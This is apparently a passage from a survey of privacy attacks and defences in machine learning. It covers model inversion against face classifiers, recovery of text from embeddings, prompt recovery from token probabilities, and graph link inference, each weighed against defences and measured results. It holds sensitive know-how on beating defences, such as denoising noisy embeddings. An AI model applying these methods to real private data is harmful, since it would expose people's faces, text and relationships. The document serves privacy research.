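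Smith and colleagues attacked the three defences above and several other kinds of training. TL-DMI trains the network on public pictures first and then adjusts only its later layers on the private ones. Trap-MID plants a hidden pattern for each person that triggers that person's label, so that the search finds the pattern instead of the face. Mixup, a common technique for improving accuracy, trains on blends of two pictures. AT-AT deliberately makes a network easy to fool with tiny changes to a picture, and the researchers used it to test a theory, not as a practical defence. The table gives attack accuracy on FaceScrub for a ResNet-152:

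| Training | Test accuracy | Standard PPA | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Negative label smoothing was the best practical defence in the table by the standard test. Its advantage over MIDRE almost disappeared under the strongest attack, although the classifier was the same. Trap-MID leaked more under the new attacks than the undefended network did under standard PPA.

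The new attacks did not defeat every defence. On CelebA, attack accuracy against negative label smoothing rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. The defence may work better on CelebA, or the attack may need different settings there. The changes helped less when Smith and colleagues applied them to IF-GMI, which also adjusts the generator's inner layers, though they still noticeably improved that attack against negative label smoothing.

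Some developers had already tested their defences against informed attackers. Trap-MID's developers tested attackers who knew that the hidden patterns existed or what they looked like. MIDRE's developers tested one who knew about the erased patches, and this knowledge did not help the attacker. A defence can pass several such tests and still fail against a simple combination that nobody tried. Smith and colleagues recount that the team behind negative label smoothing tried other losses and larger steps, but never together, and so missed the weakness.

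### Two results for Mixup

The two papers differ most on Mixup. Zhang and colleagues recommend it because it cut PPA's attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 85.93% to 10.93%, reduced test accuracy by only 1.75 points, and lowered the classifier's confidence on strangers to 0.27. Attack accuracy was lowest with Mixup in seven of their eight comparisons. In the table above, Mixup gives almost no protection.

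Mixup takes two training pictures x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, draws a random weight w between 0 and 1, and trains on the blend:

x = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, y = w·y₁ + (1 − w)·y₂

The mixing weight is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and a higher α mixes the pictures more evenly. Smith and colleagues used α = 0.4, where most weights are close to 0 or 1 and the fainter picture makes up 16% of the blend on average. Zhang and colleagues used α = 2.5, which raises that average to 33%. This setting probably explains much of the difference under the standard attack (48.8% versus 10.93%), although the two groups also trained their networks separately.

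Zhang and colleagues used only standard attacks (PPA and a variant that fine-tunes the generator). They found that Mixup leaves the search with weak gradients and a reconstruction far from the target, but the same would happen if the search had merely stalled. The stronger search raised attack accuracy from 48.8% to 90.6% at α = 0.4, and neither paper reports trying it at α = 2.5. The heavier blending may remove information about each face, since label smoothing without blended images gave no protection (86.27% attack accuracy). Until someone tries the stronger search at α = 2.5, though, the 10.93% attack accuracy is only a lower bound on what the classifier leaks.

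### The trade-off with adversarial robustness

Earlier in 2026, Torp, Smith and Breuer proposed that a classifier leaks less only if it becomes less robust, meaning more easily fooled by tiny changes to a picture. Features that survive tiny changes tend to be visible to people, such as the shape of a nose, so an attacker who recovers them, rather than only fainter patterns, gets a recognisable portrait.

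The theory originally covered three defences, for which a formula based on ordinary and robust accuracy predicted leakage with a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 means perfect prediction. On other defences, the pseudo-R² fell to 0.317. Smith and colleagues suspected that weak attacks had made some of those defences look better than they were. They refitted the formula on 16 classifiers and tested it on 32 others with different defences. With the stronger attacks and the adversarially trained judging classifier, the pseudo-R² on those 32 was 0.740. The typical error was still about 16 percentage points of attack accuracy, so robustness is a rough guide to leakage.

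AT-AT supports the theory more directly, because its developers removed the robustness on purpose. It kept 94.1% test accuracy, and no attack in the table exceeded 5.8%. But when Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, an AT-AT network's accuracy fell to zero, while an ordinary network still classified 84.7% of the altered pictures correctly and a Mixup network 75.6%. If the trade-off holds, a network as robust as the Mixup one should leak much more than 10.93%, so running the stronger attack on Mixup at α = 2.5 would test both the theory and the defence.

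### Quantized models and smoothed answers

Quantization leaves a white-box attacker without a gradient, but this defence may not last. Liu and Zhu adjusted their quantized classifiers by keeping the rounding when computing outputs and replacing it with a smooth function when computing gradients. An attacker with the parameters could presumably get a gradient the same way.

Attacks that need no gradients can test whether quantization removes information, and results differed between palmprints and irises. Liu and Zhu tuned a palmprint classifier to four bits per number with a method meant to preserve privacy. Its accuracy fell from 99.01% to 96.55%, and the RL-MIA attack recovered 26% of people instead of 54%. Their iris classifier, also tuned to four bits, had 92.67% accuracy, but the same attack still recovered 86.67% of people.

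Using fewer bits doesn't reliably lower the risk either. With ordinary quantization, going from eight bits to six left the palmprint classifier's accuracy unchanged and reduced RL-MIA's success from 40% to 28%. At four bits, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 60.10%, but RL-MIA's success rose to 32%.

A service that returns only labels can hide the boundary between classes, which the BREP-MI attack relies on. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a face classifier that labels 100 noisy copies of each submitted picture and returns the majority label. Small changes to a picture then rarely change the answer, so BREP-MI learns little from testing pictures similar to a candidate. The attack's success rate fell from 73% to 21%, while the classifier kept 98.4% accuracy. More noise lowered the success rate to 8% but also lowered accuracy to 81.6%, and slightly more noise lowered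 the success rate to 4%.

This defence requires 100 runs of the model for every query, and an attacker who has the model's parameters can skip the vote. Jin and colleagues used BREP-MI's recommended settings, so their result doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the defence, for instance by probing farther from each candidate.

### What differential privacy protects

None of the defences described so far guarantees that a stronger attack will fail. Differential privacy offers a formal limit on what a trained model can reveal. A randomized training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

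P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under differential privacy with small ε and δ, training without any one record would have been almost as likely to produce the same model, so an attacker can't confidently tell whether that record was in the training data. This holds even if the attacker knows the training method. Developers usually achieve this guarantee with DP-SGD, which limits how far any one example can move the parameters in a training step and then adds random noise to the step.

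Differential privacy for each record doesn't hide what the records have in common. The CelebA classifiers in these studies train on about 30 photographs of each person. If the developer removes one, the classifier still learns the face from the other 29. The guarantee for all 30 together is only 30ε. Even with ε = 1, that gives a bound of e³⁰, or about 10¹³, which is too large to offer meaningful protection. The warfarin model similarly exposed patients who had never contributed a record, because it had learned a pattern that many patients shared.

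The developer could instead count all of a person's photographs as one record. A classifier trained with person 17's photographs would then have to behave almost the same as one trained without them, so it could not reliably recognise person 17. When a classifier's classes are people, strong protection of each person therefore conflicts with useful accuracy.

Jin and colleagues found that DP-SGD lowered BREP-MI's success from 73% to 44% while the classifier kept 97.3% accuracy, but ε was about 10⁸, too large for the formal guarantee to be meaningful. Lowering success to 17% reduced accuracy to 61.7%, and ε was still in the millions. Any protection here was a side effect of clipping and adding noise during training.

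DP-SGD is better suited to text that appears in a single record, such as a planted canary. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment on language models that measured exposure, which expresses in bits how far a model ranks the canary above similar strings. Dropout and early stopping left exposure unchanged, although they had stopped the canary attack on text classifiers. DP-SGD lowered exposure from 31.0 to 2.8 bits but raised the model's test loss by 8%.

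### Noise in text embeddings

An attack on a text embedding has to get every word right, so small changes to the vector can disrupt it. The simplest defence adds a random number to each coordinate before the embedding is stored or sent. In the paper that introduced vec2text, noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 severely damaged the attack but hardly affected search.

The same noise disrupts vec2text much more than it disrupts search. For an embedding with 768 coordinates and length 1, the noise vector has a length of about σ√768, or 0.28, and the noisy embedding's cosine with the original is about 0.96. In the example of the painter Nabo Gass, a guess with the wrong birthday already had a cosine of 0.99, so the noise hides the small differences that vec2text needs for its last corrections. A search engine only compares the stored vector with a query, so only the part of the noise that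 lies along the query affects the similarity score, which shifts by about 0.01.

Noise ten times larger would shift every score by about 0.1, which could easily reorder the results. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) concludes that search stays effective only with minimal noise, which makes it hard to balance privacy and usefulness by adding noise.

Even this small amount of noise protects less than it first appeared to. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for someone who sees only noisy embeddings. Ordinary vec2text fails partly because the attacker's guesses also pass through the noisy encoder, so the difference between the stolen vector and the guess's vector contains noise from both. The combined noise has a length of about 0.39, while the true distance between vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 is only 0.14.

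The new attack cleans each vector before using it. The attacker trains a denoiser h, which takes a noisy vector y and estimates the clean vector z. The obvious training goal is to minimize ‖h(y) − z‖², but the attacker never sees z. A result from statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives a goal with the same average value that doesn't require it:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

Here d is the number of coordinates, and the divergence, div h(y), measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in y. The first term keeps the denoiser's output close to its input, and the second penalizes copying the noise.

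A very simple denoiser shows how this works. Suppose h multiplies y by a constant c. The divergence is then c·d, and the expression is smallest at

c = 1 − dσ² / ‖y‖²

For the embedding above, dσ² is 0.077 and ‖y‖² is typically 1.077, so c is about 0.93. An attacker who knew the clean vector would choose the same constant. Shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction, so this denoiser wouldn't help vec2text. But a neural network can learn from many noisy vectors which directions real embeddings use and suppress the rest.

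Wang and colleagues trained such a network together with vec2text's decoder and corrector. The attacker needs to know σ but can estimate it to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times. Compared with vec2text on noisy embeddings, the attack raised BLEU by about 154% and two other measures of word overlap by 32% to 60%. These relative gains show that noise is a weaker defence against an informed attacker, but not how much private text the attacker recovers. A 154% gain could mean a rise in BLEU from 4 to 10 or from 20 to 51.

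### Learned noise, masking and rounding

A developer can also choose the direction of the noise. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to add a change of fixed length to each embedding. The training rewards changes that keep the embedding close to the original, lower a separate classifier's estimate that the text contains personal information, and move the embedding towards the centre of a group of similar ones. The change must also be at right angles to a direction that the network learns to leave unchanged.

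The researchers tested this against vec2text on four text-classification datasets. Without protection, the attack recovered between 32% and 84% of sentences exactly, and with TextCrafter it recovered practically none. Ordinary Gaussian noise of similar length stopped the attack equally well but damaged the embeddings more:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no protection | Gaussian noise | TextCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|
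| Financial news | 95.5% | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| Drug side effects | 98.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% |
| Film reviews | 98.5% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| News topics | 86.0% | 63.5% | 74.5% |

TextCrafter still lowered accuracy by 11.5 to 23 points. Tang and colleagues tested only classification, so the effect on search is unknown. Search probably needs finer distinctions than sorting news into topics does. They also assumed that the attacker has no access to the protecting network. An attacker who can submit texts and collect the protected embeddings could train on those pairs, as Wang and colleagues did for Gaussian noise.

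Zhou and colleagues describe a masking defence in which the developer replaces only the vector's first coordinate with a number that identifies the text's language. On a collection of search benchmarks, the attack's BLEU fell from 61.6 to 4.7 while search quality stayed the same, though the defence was far weaker on multilingual encoders. The other coordinates are intact, so the vector must still contain nearly all of the text. The defence probably works because the attacker's decoder was not trained on such vectors, and a decoder trained on them might recover most of what was lost.

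Rounding each coordinate has a similar weakness. Rounding to two decimal places moves the example embedding by only about 0.08, much less than the noise above. If the coordinates vary independently, the rounded vector can still hold around 3,000 bits, while a 32-token text needs 476. Unlike random noise, rounding also gives the same result every time, so the attacker can round the embedding of each guess in the same way, and the correct text will match the stolen vector exactly.

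*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* also describes multiplying every embedding by a factor known only to the user. If the factor is a single positive number, it changes a vector's length but not its direction. Vec2text searches for a matching direction, so an attacker could undo the defence by rescaling every vector to length 1.

Eguard, another defence in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, passes each embedding through an extra network trained to remove information about the exact text. Its developers report that inversion recovered only about 4% of the words, while classification, search and summarization kept more than 98% of their quality. This is a much better balance of privacy and usefulness than noise achieves, which makes Eguard an obvious target for an adaptive attack.

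### Limiting next-token probabilities

Services that return next-token probabilities can expose hidden prompts, because the log-ratios of those probabilities reveal the model's final hidden state. One proposed defence is to raise the sampling temperature. This divides every logit by T, so the log-ratio becomes

log(pᵢ / p_r) = (wᵢ − w_r)·h / T

An attacker who sees precise probabilities still obtains h divided by the temperature T. The defence can confuse an inversion model trained at another temperature, but it removes almost no information.

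Returning fewer probabilities is more effective. If a service reports only the 20 most likely tokens, the attacker gets 19 log-ratios per generated token, while one hidden state of GPT-3.5 Turbo has an estimated 4,600 numbers. The attacker can collect more log-ratios from later tokens, but each token's log-ratios come from a different hidden state. Users also lose the full probabilities, which some rely on, for instance to check how certain a model is. Zhou and colleagues note that the studies of these defences report no measure of that loss.

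### Hiding links, and hiding people

Graph defences mostly try to hide links, and differential privacy needs a separate definition of a record for this. Link-level privacy compares two datasets that differ in one link, so it hides whether Anna and Ben are friends. Node-level privacy is stronger. It compares two datasets that differ in one node and all its links, so it hides whether Anna is in the network at all.

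The difference is large for people with many links. If each link has a guarantee of ε = 1, an attacker's odds about one friendship can change by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7 (ignoring δ). For Anna's 100 friendships together, the guarantee is only 100ε, so the limit is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

GAP, a method for training graph neural networks, adds Gaussian noise during message passing, when each node sums its neighbours' vectors. Suppose every vector has length 1 and Anna has 100 friends, including Ben. Deleting the link between Anna and Ben changes two sums by at most 1 each, a total change of at most √2. Deleting Anna changes the sums of all 100 friends, a total change of √100 = 10, even before counting her own sum. Hiding Anna therefore takes at least seven times as much noise as hiding one friendship, and people with more friends need more noise. With node-level privacy on a Facebook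 network, GAP held a membership inference attack to an AUC of 50.2% to 52.7% for values of ε from 1 to 16, according to Zhou and colleagues. Accuracy on the model's own task was 63.2% at ε = 8. The formal guarantee is weak at ε = 8, since e⁸ is about 3,000, so the attack nearly failed in this experiment but a better one could succeed.

Adding noise to the links themselves is harder because links are so rare. Randomized response keeps each node pair's true value, linked or unlinked, with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. On Cora with ε = 1, it would turn about 27% of the 3.66 million unlinked pairs into false links. The graph would then contain some 984,000 false links and about 4,000 of its 5,429 real ones, whereas such noise would barely alter a photograph's pixels. DPRR, a defence for social networks, samples from the noisy links so that each person ends up with roughly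 the right number. That can be enough for classifying whole graphs, but with a small ε most of the remaining links would still be false.

GRASP protects node embeddings instead. For each node, it chooses at random between noise shared with other nodes and noise unique to that node. Shared noise makes two nodes look more alike than they are, and separate noise makes them look less alike, so an attack that ranks pairs by similarity gets the order wrong. On Cora, the attack's AUC fell from 95.8% to 74.8%, while the network's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.5%.

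MC-GPB removes link information during training. According to *Beyond Homophily*, the training objective rewards correct labels and penalizes every layer for depending on the adjacency matrix, and the developer also drops random links so that the network can't memorize them. Zhou and colleagues report that on Cora, MC-GPB lowered the AUC of a similarity attack from 76.6% to 70.6% and reduced the network's accuracy by 3%. On the USA air-traffic network, the same setting reduced accuracy by 16.8%. They also found that MC-GPB lowered the AUC of their own stronger attack, MC-GRA, but they had not adapted that attack to the defence.

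No defence of the model can make an attacker less successful than they would be without the model. On Cora, comparing the words in the dataset's papers already gives an AUC of 80.3%, and accurate model predictions raise it further. Defences have more to protect when links join nodes with different labels, since neither the predictions nor a similarity rule reveals those links. MC-GPB+, the extended version of MC-GPB, adds a training term for them.
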